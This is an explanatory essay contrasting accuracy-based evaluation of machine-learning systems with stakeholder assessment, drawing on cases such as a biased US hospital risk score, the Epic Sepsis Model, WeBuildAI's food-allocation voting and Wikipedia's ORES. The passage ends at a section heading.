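# Whose interests machine-learning systems serve, and how to assess this beyond accuracy

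## What accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Machine-learning systems find patterns in past records and use them to predict something about new cases. Hospitals, welfare offices, employers and social media companies use them to help decide who gets care, money, work or an audience. Developers mostly judge these systems by accuracy-based evaluation, which means running a system on test data (cases kept out of training) and counting how often its outputs match the recorded answers. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people and computers work together, have developed another method called stakeholder assessment, which examines how a system affects each group, using criteria drawn from those groups' interests and values. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system, as they did for a risk score that American hospitals use to choose patients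 for extra care.

### The hospital risk score

Many US health systems offer "high-risk care management" to patients with complex illnesses, giving them dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems buy software that ranks patients, and they give the places mostly to people near the top. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such ranking using the input data, the scores, the quantity that the developers had trained the software to predict, and the patients' later outcomes. Outsiders rarely have access to all of these.

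The team studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm scored each patient using insurance claims from the previous year (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race). Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically marked for enrolment. Doctors of patients who scored above the 55th received some background data and a prompt to consider the programme.

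Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score, so the score did not track need consistently across the two groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

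Obermeyer and colleagues then ran the same comparison on costs and found little difference between Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone checking the algorithm against spending would have judged it accurate for both races.

The explanation is the model's *target*, the quantity that developers train a model to predict or increase. Here the target was total medical spending in the coming year. Spending was a *proxy* for illness, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. The proxy looks sensible because sick people generally cost more, but Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the authors point to other possible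 causes, such as transport, the demands of jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, they write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

The paper gives two estimates of how much a different target would change, and they are easily confused. In the better-known one, the Black share of automatically selected patients rises from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No hospital could do this in advance, because it requires next year's health records. The more practical estimate comes from models the researchers trained on the same kind of data, changing only the target.

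| Target of the new model | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting the outcome its developers trained it to predict, and none does badly on the others. Yet the share of Black patients among those ranked highest nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Doctors, who had the final say over most enrolments, corrected little of this disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random within each score band.

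The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing only the model's target, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the company planned to include the change in a later version.

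Reporters soon identified the company as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and in October 2019 New York State regulators told it to stop using the tool unless it could show that the tool did not discriminate. In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule that requires hospitals and insurers receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such software. Researchers have also returned to the case. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question for developers about whether the target is a suitable proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a statistic meant to flag a distorted target from a small sample, here 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs, rather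 than the target, affects which patients the score selects.

### Counting right and wrong answers

The way accuracy is calculated explains why the figures did not reveal the problem. Suppose a hospital turns its score into a yes-or-no flag and records whether each patient became a high-cost case. Every patient then falls into one of four boxes, which together make up the *confusion matrix*. A flagged patient is a true positive if they become a high-cost case and a false positive if they don't. An unflagged patient is a false negative if they become one and a true negative if they don't.

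The common measures are ratios of these counts. Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of all cases that are true positives or true negatives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real positives. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real positives that the model flagged. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that the model flagged.

These ratios can look very different for one and the same model. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals deployed before any independent evaluation, raises an alarm when a patient seems to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays: sensitivity 33%, precision 12%, and a false positive rate of 17%. Those rates fit a hospital in which about 66 of every 1,000 stays involve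 sepsis, which gives roughly this matrix:

| Per 1,000 hospital stays | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 (true positives) | 44 (false negatives) |
| No sepsis | 159 (false positives) | 775 (true negatives) |

The model misses two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and nearly nine alarms in ten are false. Its accuracy in the narrow sense is still about 80%. A model that never raised an alarm at all would score 93%, because most patients don't have sepsis. So people who take accuracy seriously report several ratios side by side, and they argue about which of them matter for the job at hand. (Which of them ought to be equal across social groups is a separate quarrel, and it comes up with Amsterdam's welfare-application model.)

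More ratios would not have revealed the problem with the hospital risk score, though. A patient with five chronic illnesses who seldom manages to see a doctor costs little this year and will cost little next year, so the model gives a low score and the hospital doesn't flag the patient. This is a true negative if the outcome being predicted is spending, but a serious false negative if it is illness. Accuracy, precision and related measures are all calculated against whichever outcome was recorded, so none of them can show that it was the wrong one to use.

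### Whether the target is the right one

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before machine learning, because they wanted to measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly. They use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare language models. A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence for a claim about the underlying ability. For a risk score, the parallel question is whether the recorded outcome treated as the correct answer reflects what the score is supposed to predict.

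Deciding which target a system should predict takes an argument about what the system is for, plus evidence from outside the target, such as the blood tests that Obermeyer and colleagues used. More computation on the same data can't settle the question. A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for illness, and it misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. Illness may not be the right target either, because the programme is meant to find patients who will *benefit* from extra care, and health systems simply assume that the neediest will benefit most. The team's results make a strong case that illness is a better target than spending, but they don't establish that it is the best one.

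*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions people make when they treat an accurate model as fit for use. It starts with what a buyer wants to know, which is how the model will interact with the whole setting around it, and gets from there to an accuracy figure in six steps, each of which leaves something out.

1. Only consequences count. How the developers got their data, and whether they consulted anyone, drops out.
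2. The setting shrinks to the model's inputs and the recorded answers. Doctors, appointment slots and feedback effects disappear, and the recorded answer becomes the truth.
3. Once the model has made its prediction, the evaluator ignores the inputs. Breakdowns by type of case go with them.
4. Effects on a person become one number, and the evaluator averages that number across people.
5. All mistakes of a kind count the same, so accuracy becomes the probability that the prediction equals the recorded answer, P(ŷ = y).
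6. The test data stand in for the cases that the model will meet in use.

Most attempts to improve evaluation fix one or two of these steps and leave the others unchanged. The usual fairness check fixes step 3 by reporting error rates for each group. This would not have helped with the hospital score, because its cost predictions were fine for each group. The damage came from step 2, where spending was treated as the ground truth about patients.

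### Systems that do not work at all

Accuracy still matters, because many AI products don't do their job. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that ethicists and regulators tend to assume that these products work, and then debate whether what they do is fair, explicable or wise. From a public database of more than 800 incidents, the paper identifies 283 between 2012 and 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the harm. It sorts the failures into four families: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. Predicting criminality from a face belongs to the first family, because no version of the product could work.

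Asking about error rates can show what went wrong with a system without a theory of the values of the people it affects. In 2015, for example, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for foreign students who had paid somebody else to sit their English exam in Britain. It labelled 97% of all 58,459 UK tests suspicious, classing 58% as invalid and 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check the results, began cancelling visas without first taking expert opinion on the quality of the voice evidence. Experts later put the error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, though only some of them won by disproving the charge.

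Raji and colleagues also treat this as a matter of tactics. "If a product works, we can weigh its costs and benefits," they write, but if it doesn't, it should be withdrawn without that weighing. A product's failure to work is usually easier to prove than an injustice, and consumer protection law already covers such failures.

I think most readers of the cases Raji and colleagues present would agree that they are right to ask first whether a system works, but that question needs to specify the task. Their examples of dysfunctional products include a hospital algorithm that favoured healthier over sicker patients, evidently the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. It worked for forecasting spending but worked badly for its stated purpose, finding patients with complex needs. Raji and colleagues concede that expectations of a product depend on who holds them, but they reject "meeting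 stakeholder expectations" as a definition of functioning because it would include all of ethics. Measuring accuracy can show that a system fails at its task, in which case it serves nobody except perhaps its seller. If the system succeeds, somebody still has to ask who chose the task and who lives with the result.

### Stakeholders, values and the public interest

The vocabulary for that question comes mainly from value sensitive design, an approach to building technology that Batya Friedman and colleagues began in the 1990s. *Direct stakeholders* use the system, while *indirect stakeholders* are affected by it without using it. In the hospital, the doctors and care managers who see the scores are direct stakeholders, and the patients, most of whom have never heard of the score, are indirect ones. The *operator* is the company or public body that deploys the system and sets its target. Here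 the manufacturer chose the target and the hospital deployed the score, and splitting the role this way makes it easy for each to regard the choice of target as the other's responsibility.

A *design value* is something people hold important that a design can support or harm, such as privacy, autonomy or fairness. A *value tension* is a conflict in which serving one value or group harms another. The table of retrained models shows one. A hospital that moves from the cost target to the illness target captures more of the illness (14.8% instead of 10.5%) and less of the spending (12.1% instead of 16.5%). Hospitals join the programme partly to save money, so the change works against one of their aims. Because places are limited, some costly patients also lose theirs to sicker ones.

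Groups can also disagree about which values matter most. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes how a Dutch government organisation chose criteria for judging language models. An advisory board ranked the criteria, and 429 users of the organisation's internal chat assistant answered similar questions. The users put quality and factual correctness far ahead of everything else, and they scored sustainability and inclusion much lower than the board did. The project team used their answers mostly to check the list for gaps, and recommended giving users more weight next time. The users work with the assistant every day, while the board also represented people who will never use it, so better measurement would not show either ranking to be wrong.

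Appeals to the *public interest* are supposed to settle such conflicts. The phrase means what is good for the members of a society as a public, beyond the sum of customers' wants, but philosophers have never agreed on what that includes. Jeremy Bentham thought that a community's interest was the sum of its members' interests. On his view, one adds up gains and losses across all patients and picks the target with the highest total, even if a small group always loses. Brian Barry, a political philosopher writing in the 1960s, took the public interest to be the interests that people share as members of the public. Everyone may share an interest in hospitals that treat the sickest first, since nobody knows who will fall ill. But people often have no shared interest of this kind that would settle the harder choices.

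On a procedural account, the public interest is whatever emerges when the people affected debate the matter under fair conditions. John Dewey provided much of the basis for this view in 1927, when he defined a public as everyone indirectly affected by other people's dealings, seriously enough that the effects need looking after. This is close to a definition of indirect stakeholders. The account's weakness is that a fair procedure can still lead to a bad decision, and somebody has to decide who takes part.

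Theresa Züger and Hadi Asghari lean towards the procedural view in *AI for the public* (2022) and set five conditions for calling a system public-interest AI: the operator must justify it publicly, it must serve equality, the people concerned must take part in deliberation about it or in its design, it must have technical safeguards, and it must be open to validation by others. The hospital score does poorly on these conditions. Patients had no part in choosing spending as the target, and an outside check became possible only because one hospital's data happened to include everything the check needed. High accuracy would count at most towards the technical safeguards.

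### What researchers actually evaluate

Machine-learning research has long concentrated on the qualities that accuracy captures. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19, and noted every quality the papers presented as a merit. Highly cited papers are not typical, but they are the ones students imitate. Performance came up in 96% of them, generalisation to new data in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight mentioned no social need or effect, and two referred to possible negative impacts.

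Hutchinson and colleagues examined the measurements used in 200 papers on language and vision from 2017 to 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 76 reported accuracy or error rate, and 74 reported related measures that combine precision and recall. Only 26 gave any error bars. They found no fairness analyses. Most of these papers aimed to show that a learning method was good, and these practices are defensible for that purpose. They become a problem when a hospital or a ministry uses them to decide whether to buy a system.

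Language models have taken over much of the field since those counts were made. Newer counts show more variety but a similar main focus. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. Just over half (53.4%) came with any evidence that they measured what they claimed to. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with a stored answer. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself, so they treat a model that scores well on mathematics problems as able to reason mathematically.

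*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 studies gathered in January 2025. Accuracy featured in 57.9% of them, privacy in two studies and security in none. Fairness and inclusiveness featured in 37.7%, but the true share is probably a good deal lower, because the coding scheme puts words such as "concise" and "comprehensive" under that heading.

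Developers report even less about the social effects of their models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with new models, and 248 later sources, from 0 to 3 for detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of data labellers. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Part of the gap arises because the team found the outside studies by searching for work on those topics. That does not as easily explain why developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, or why their reporting on bias fell as well. One developer interviewed for the study said that such evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Outside evaluators can supply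 some of the missing information, but only the developer knows how much electricity the training used or what the labellers earned.

Even this broad survey covers only properties that a developer can examine before anyone uses the model. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on trust, inequality and employment because those depend on where an operator installs the system and whom it affects there.

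## How stakeholders and values are turned into an assessment

Unlike accuracy-based evaluation, stakeholder assessment has no standard procedure. Practitioners have to decide whom to consult, which of their concerns to count, and what to do when those concerns conflict. Four methods show the range of answers. Value sensitive design is at one end, where a design team studies people and then makes the decisions itself. An experiment in which a charity's donors, volunteers and recipients built a rule for allocating its food is at the other. The two methods in between are a ready-made list of values with checks for each, and a method that scores one system separately for every group it affects.

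### Value sensitive design

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the work into three kinds of investigation, which a team repeats as it learns more. In a *conceptual* investigation, the team identifies the direct and indirect stakeholders and the values the technology affects, and defines each value precisely enough to check. In an *empirical* investigation, it studies those people using methods such as interviews, surveys and experiments. In a *technical* investigation, it examines which features of the technology help or hinder a value, or builds features that support it better.

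One of their projects, on cookies (the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer), went through the whole cycle. The team started from the value of informed consent and broke it into five conditions: the website discloses what it is doing, and the user understands this, is competent to decide, decides freely and has a clear chance to refuse. The team then checked the Netscape and Microsoft browsers of 1995 to 1999 against these conditions. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default and gave no information about the harm a cookie might do. So the team built a sidebar for the Mozilla browser that listed each cookie as it arrived. Trials of the design led the team to add a sixth condition, minimal distraction, because people who are constantly asked for consent may start to click without reading.

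Indirect stakeholders are harder to identify than users because they never interact with the system. In another project, researchers covered an office window with a large screen showing live video of the plaza outside. They compared its effects on office workers' heart rates and task performance with those of the real window and a blank covering. Early results suggested that people looked at the screen as often as at the real window but recovered less from mild stress. While planning the study, the researchers noticed that the camera also affected everyone who walked across the plaza, because it displayed their images in a stranger's office. Measuring the office workers could not show how these people felt about the camera, so the researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men objected, whether the pictures went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person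 or millions would see them. Friedman and colleagues say that patients can be overlooked in the same way, because designers have often built medical records systems around insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, with too little regard for patients' privacy.

Sometimes stakeholders disagree so widely that no team could design for all their values at once. UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a city will grow over twenty years or more, serves people who want walkable neighbourhoods, people who want room for business and people who want the government to leave their property alone. Its developers committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy, and kept these separate from the stakeholders' values, which the program was to measure without ranking. Users choose from a menu of indicators, such as the acres of farmland lost each year or the share of trips people make by car. Fairness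 was technically demanding, because simulating walking needs a much finer map than simulating driving. The developers also tested accuracy, which mattered in this project because it gave opposing sides a reason to trust the same forecast. Starting from 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, the program forecast where jobs would be in 1994, and its forecast had a correlation of 0.917 with the actual pattern, allowing for errors of one map cell.

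A team using value sensitive design starts with an existing or planned technology and evidence about the people it affects. The team then produces a changed design or a list of requirements for one. Stakeholders supply much of the evidence, but the designers interpret it and make the trade-offs.

### A circle of values

*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) gives assessors a starting list of eleven values, collected from published statements of AI ethics. It arranges them in a circle, following Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic human values. Neighbouring values, such as privacy and security, share a motive, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

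| One side of the circle | Opposite side |
|---|---|
| Conservation: privacy, security, performance | Openness: transparency, explainability |
| Universalism: respect for public interest, fairness, non-discrimination | Individual empowerment: contestability, human control, human agency |

Accuracy is only one of five criteria for performance in this scheme. The others are efficient use of memory, training time, energy and data.

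An assessment has five steps. The team chooses the values that matter for its project, breaks each into criteria, and picks observable signs that a system meets them. A sign may be a number (such as an error rate), a practice (such as a complaints procedure), or a document (such as a signed consent form). The team then identifies the stakeholders who should discuss the results, and finds a way to explain the system to each group.

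The paper follows an imaginary team whose model accepts or refuses life insurance applications based on the applicant's physical condition, job, insurance history, and personal and family medical history. The team picks explainability and privacy. For explainability, the team needs a separate tool to explain each decision after it is made, because the model is too complex to read directly. Privacy requires consent, data protection, and people's control over their own data. The two values are on opposite sides of the circle, and they conflict here because some explanation tools compare an applicant with people in the training data and could expose those people's medical details.

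The team then brings in four groups: its own developers, outside auditors, domain experts (doctors and an insurance specialist) and ordinary applicants. Developers and auditors get software that calculates how an applicant would have to differ for the decision to change. Doctors and applicants get the same information as plain answers to questions such as "Why?" and "Why not?". To explain privacy, the team gives developers and auditors a standard data sheet and gives applicants icons and a dashboard. Yurrita and colleagues found no privacy tools made for domain experts.

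The framework lists three criteria under respect for the public interest: whether the technology is desirable at all in its setting, whether it benefits society, and how it affects the environment. The signs that a system meets them are a diverse and inclusive forum for discussion and a measure of social and environmental impact. This is less detailed than the entry for fairness, which offers eight definitions and a set of error rates to calculate. An appendix to the paper adds aids for the discussion, including a chart that plots people's vulnerability against their dependence on the decision. An insurer that took these criteria seriously would have to ask whether it should refuse people because of their relatives' illnesses, a question it couldn't settle by calculating error rates.

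The process produces a checklist with supporting evidence and a group of people informed enough to debate it. Yurrita and colleagues want that group to negotiate the trade-offs, though they concede that good explanations alone will not resolve a conflict. But the stakeholders join at the fourth step, after the team has chosen the values, the criteria and the signs. The insurance applicants can debate how to balance privacy against explainability, but they may have preferred to discuss who gets insured.

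### Separate scores for separate groups

Recommender systems, which choose which songs, products or job candidates to show someone, are a clear example of the problem of competing interests. Researchers have judged them almost entirely by how well they serve the person who receives the recommendations. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring a system separately for each group with a stake in it. The paper's examples are hypothetical. Most come from music streaming, but the one in the third-party row below comes from recruitment, where the law gives governments a direct interest.

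| Group | Example | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Listeners | Ratings, growth in musical knowledge |
| Providers | Artists and record labels | Exposure, revenue |
| Upstream | Songwriters | Royalties |
| Downstream | Concert venues | Ticket sales |
| Operator | The streaming service | Revenue, customers kept |
| Third parties | A government enforcing equal treatment in hiring | Gap between men's and women's chances of being contacted, among qualified candidates |

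Evaluators identify the stakeholder groups, then interview or survey them about their values. They turn those values into goals and the goals into measures, and members of each group check that the measures capture what they meant. The assessment can also include wider social values, such as keeping local musical traditions alive or saving energy.

Suppose an artist wants the service to help build an audience. Burke and colleagues define the audience A as everyone who played the artist's songs more than some minimum number of times in the past month. They then count n, the listeners outside A who were recommended one of the artist's songs and played it to the end. The score is m = n / |A|, where |A| is the size of the audience. A singer with 400 regular listeners who gains 60 such listeners scores 0.15. A star with two million regular listeners who gains 40,000 scores 0.02, but this is not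 necessarily a problem for the star, since most people already know the music. Burke and colleagues call the measure a rough proxy. It is undefined for a beginner with no audience, because the formula divides by zero.

An evaluator can calculate m for every artist on a service even if the company trained its recommender purely to keep subscribers. Obermeyer and colleagues did much the same when they checked the hospital risk score against illness. The practical obstacle is data, because public datasets contain little about anyone except consumers, and companies fear that artists who learn how the recommender treats them will use the knowledge to manipulate it.

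The result is a row of scores, which may be enough. But if the evaluator has to choose between two systems, someone must decide how to combine the scores. For example, one system might score 0.9 for listeners, 0.3 for artists and 0.9 for the operator, while another scores 0.7 for all three. Both have a plain average of 0.7. If listeners count for 60% and the others for 20% each, the first system scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.70. If the evaluator requires at least 0.5 for every group, the first system is ruled out. Burke and colleagues describe both weighting and minimum scores, along with statistical methods that learn the trade-off from experts' judgements.

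Burke and colleagues reproduce a simulation of a recommender that may offer any item whose predicted customer rating is above some threshold, and that prioritises the profitable ones among these. Profit peaks at a threshold of 4.5. At 4.9 the recommender has too few items to choose from, and at 3.0 customers reject many of its suggestions. Customers' interests count in this calculation only because unhappy customers buy less. Who should set such a threshold is a question of governance. Burke and colleagues leave it open, though they note that companies usually have a very definite answer.

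### Models that vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the stakeholders make that decision. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that can use it. Someone has to choose a recipient for each donation. Choosing the nearest organisation saves the volunteer time, but the one with the greatest need may be a long drive away. The participants were three employees, six donors, six volunteers and eight people from recipient organisations.

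The method has five stages.

1. Each participant answers a series of questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation.
2. Software fits a model to each participant's answers. A common technique assumes that a person values a recipient according to a weighted sum of its features plus some random noise, U = w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ + ε, where each x is a feature such as distance or local poverty. It then finds the weights w that make the person's actual choices most likely. Someone who keeps picking the needier organisation over the nearer one gets a large weight on need.
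3. When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients.
4. The software combines the rankings by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives points for each position.
5. An employee sees the recommended recipients with an explanation, and makes the final choice.

When three recipients are ranked, a first place earns two points, a second place earns one and a last place earns none. Here is an invented vote among three models.

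| Model of | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Last (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer | Pantry | School | Shelter |
| A recipient organisation | Shelter | School | Pantry |
| An employee | School | Pantry | Shelter |

The school gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, the pantry 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and the shelter 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, so the school gets the food. Counting only first places would give a three-way tie, which the Borda count breaks in favour of the school, the only recipient that no model ranks last.

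Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on records of past donations. It distributed food more equitably than the charity's human dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency. Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, and they trusted the combined algorithm and thought it fair. They also became more sympathetic to the charity's difficulties. The exercise revealed inconsistencies in how employees had been making decisions, which is useful even if a charity never adopts the algorithm.

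The distributional result is firmer than the finding that people considered the algorithm fair, though it comes from a replay of old cases. The people who called the algorithm fair had helped to build it, so their approval is weaker evidence of what other volunteers or hungry families would think. Lee and colleagues also found that the way they asked people to build their models may have influenced the beliefs people expressed, so a different questionnaire might have produced somewhat different models.

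### Who chooses the values

Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues criticized value sensitive design, warning that designers who bring a catalogue of values may overlook what matters to the people they study. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that if a value is whatever people consider important in life, designers cannot tell a moral claim from a mere preference. An assessor will find it hard to meet both objections, because replacing a fixed list of values with an open one addresses the first but raises the second.

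Friedman and David Hendry replied in a 2019 book by committing the method to three values (human well-being, justice and dignity) and leaving the rest open. Yurrita and colleagues don't claim that their eleven values are universal, and they invite users to add to them. They also say that nobody has yet tested whether the framework gives valid and consistent results across settings. They argue for having a list because engineers often struggle to recognise ethical issues, and a prompt helps. That seems right, although the researchers still decide what goes on the list. A team with no list will probably fall back on accuracy and perhaps bias, because it has tools for those.

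*Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (Simson, Draxler and colleagues, 2025) counted the models that a developer could reasonably build for one ordinary task, predicting which Americans have public health cover. Four design decisions, including whether to use race or sex as inputs and whether to drop some groups from the data, gave 16,352 models. Four further decisions about how to evaluate the models brought the total to 784,896 combinations. The researchers put these decisions to volunteers on a public science website and ruled out options that a large majority found unacceptable. In a review that the paper cites, only 10% of 80 participatory AI projects involved stakeholders in choices like these.

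*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 case study by Northeastern University's Data Culture Group, shows what a developer can learn by asking. It describes a classifier built for Pregnancy Justice, an American legal organisation that tracks prosecutions of people over pregnancy, miscarriage or birth. Each week the classifier picks out news articles that may report such a case. After its launch in November 2024, the staff marked a large share of its articles as irrelevant (the case study gives 40% in one place and 55% in another). The developers call this the false positive rate, but it is a share of the articles returned, so it is actually one minus precision.

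Retraining the simple word-counting model on the staff's own labels cut the error rate to around 10%. Some more advanced language models did slightly better, with rates as low as 7%, but took 18 to 105 times as long to run. The slowest model tested took 353 times as long and did worse. The developers and Pregnancy Justice agreed to keep the simple model, partly for environmental reasons. The carbon argument is weak at this scale, since the results table measures emissions in milligrams, but the retrained model's speed and low error rate still justify the choice.

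The last remedy was to raise the score an article needed before the classifier passed it on. This would have removed more irrelevant articles but also missed some relevant ones. When the developers explained the trade-off, the staff said they wanted the false positives, because articles about related policies and prosecutions helped them understand the context of their cases. The developers had been working hard to remove something their users valued, and they could not have discovered this by testing against the relevance labels. This conversation was with the classifier's direct stakeholders, however, and the post reports no consultation with the people whose prosecutions the articles describe.

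### What a combined score hides

Burke and colleagues warn that a system with better average performance may also treat some users or artists much worse, so they advise evaluators to look at subgroups and individuals too. Voting can also leave one group consistently worse off. In the invented food vote, two of the three models put the shelter last. If they do so for every donation, the shelter may never receive anything, however badly it needs the food. Borda points record the order of a voter's preferences but not their strength, so a volunteer's slight dislike of a long drive can count as much as a family's missed dinner.

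The outcome also depends on which options are on the ballot. Suppose two models rank the pantry first, the shelter second and the school last, while one ranks the shelter first, the school second and the pantry last. The pantry and the shelter tie with four points each. If the school, which no model puts first, is removed, the pantry wins by two votes to one. Whoever draws up the shortlist can therefore change the outcome even if no model changes the order in which it ranks the remaining options.

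*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) takes the objection further and includes WeBuildAI in its criticism. Using the example of algorithms that assign students to schools, the paper argues that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. Parents can rank five bad schools, but they can't use the ranking to say that the city should improve them. People who fill in separate questionnaires also don't get the chance to persuade one another.

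Lee and colleagues have a partial answer. Their participants' choices determined what the algorithm would aim for, so they did more than pick between finished options. Earlier studies had collected people's opinions about fairness but left developers to interpret them and make the final decisions. People who agree on a principle also tend to disagree about thresholds and trade-offs, and software needs an exact setting for each. The realistic alternative at 412 Food Rescue was a few dispatchers with inconsistent habits, not an assembly of citizens. This is a good defence of the method for sharing out food among known recipients, but it is less convincing where people dispute whether the system should exist, because participants can't raise that question by choosing between pairs of its outputs.

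Other rules protect minorities better than a sum does. Practitioners of value sensitive design use one called *value dams and flows*. They first discard any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects, then favour the remaining options that many people like. However, this lets a few determined objectors block a change that would help everyone else. Reporting each group's score separately avoids both problems, but leaves the operator free to choose the trade-off.

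### People who are hard to reach

The researchers with the camera could walk out to the plaza and talk to the people in the picture, but most indirect stakeholders are harder to find. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) reports interviews with three data workers, three activists, three researchers and three developers, all of whom influence AI systems without a direct contract with one. Such secondary stakeholders only partly overlap with indirect stakeholders. For example, a patient whom a hospital score ranks too low is an indirect stakeholder but has no influence over the score, whereas a data worker helps to make the product. Both are left out when developers consult only their users.

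Ajmani and colleagues argue that meaningful participation has three levels, each depending on the one below: people must know about their part in a system, then agree to it, then be able to shape it. Their interviewees often didn't get beyond the lowest levels. A content moderator whom the paper calls Fiona didn't realise that her work was training an AI system. "Sabrina", a volunteer moderator on a site whose text feeds language models, did know, but could refuse only by leaving a community she cared about. "Katie", who labelled photographs for small payments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said that most workers click past the long consent documents because reading them costs them money.

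Researchers who wanted to do better could explain a study to its participants, but not to the millions of people whose writing ends up in a training set. One of them, "Maddie", published articles for the general public about language models, but found the effort hollow because she could not know whether the articles reached the people whose data she used.

Twelve interviews can't show how common these experiences are, and Ajmani and colleagues don't claim they do. They advertised for participants through researchers' chat groups, activists' mailing lists and forums for moderators, so the people they interviewed already belonged to some network. People who belong to none are presumably even harder to consult.

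One interviewee, "Falen", is a clinician who labels mental-health sessions for a company. She knows what her work is for, supports it, and can turn down sessions she finds too distressing. "Sean", who develops farming tools, went through agricultural advisers to reach farmers who feared that the technology would disrupt their way of working. Such intermediaries make consultation possible where a survey would fail, provided the farmers trust them. For people who contribute data without meaning to, Maddie suggested that platforms let each user opt in or out. Sabrina thought companies could already do this but would not, because no law requires it.

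## Wikipedia's edit-scoring models

Wikipedia's volunteers have an unusual amount of say over the software that scores their edits. Anyone can edit the encyclopedia and most changes appear immediately, so volunteers known as patrollers check recent edits and *revert* (undo) the bad ones. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) calculates that checking all 290,000 daily edits across Wikipedia's language editions would take 483 hours of work a day, even at ten edits a minute. A model that can safely exclude 90% of edits from review cuts this to about 48 hours.

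In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, launched the Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES). Its models gave each edit one score for how likely it was to be damaging and another for how likely it was to have been made in good faith.

### Who labelled the edits and who used the scores

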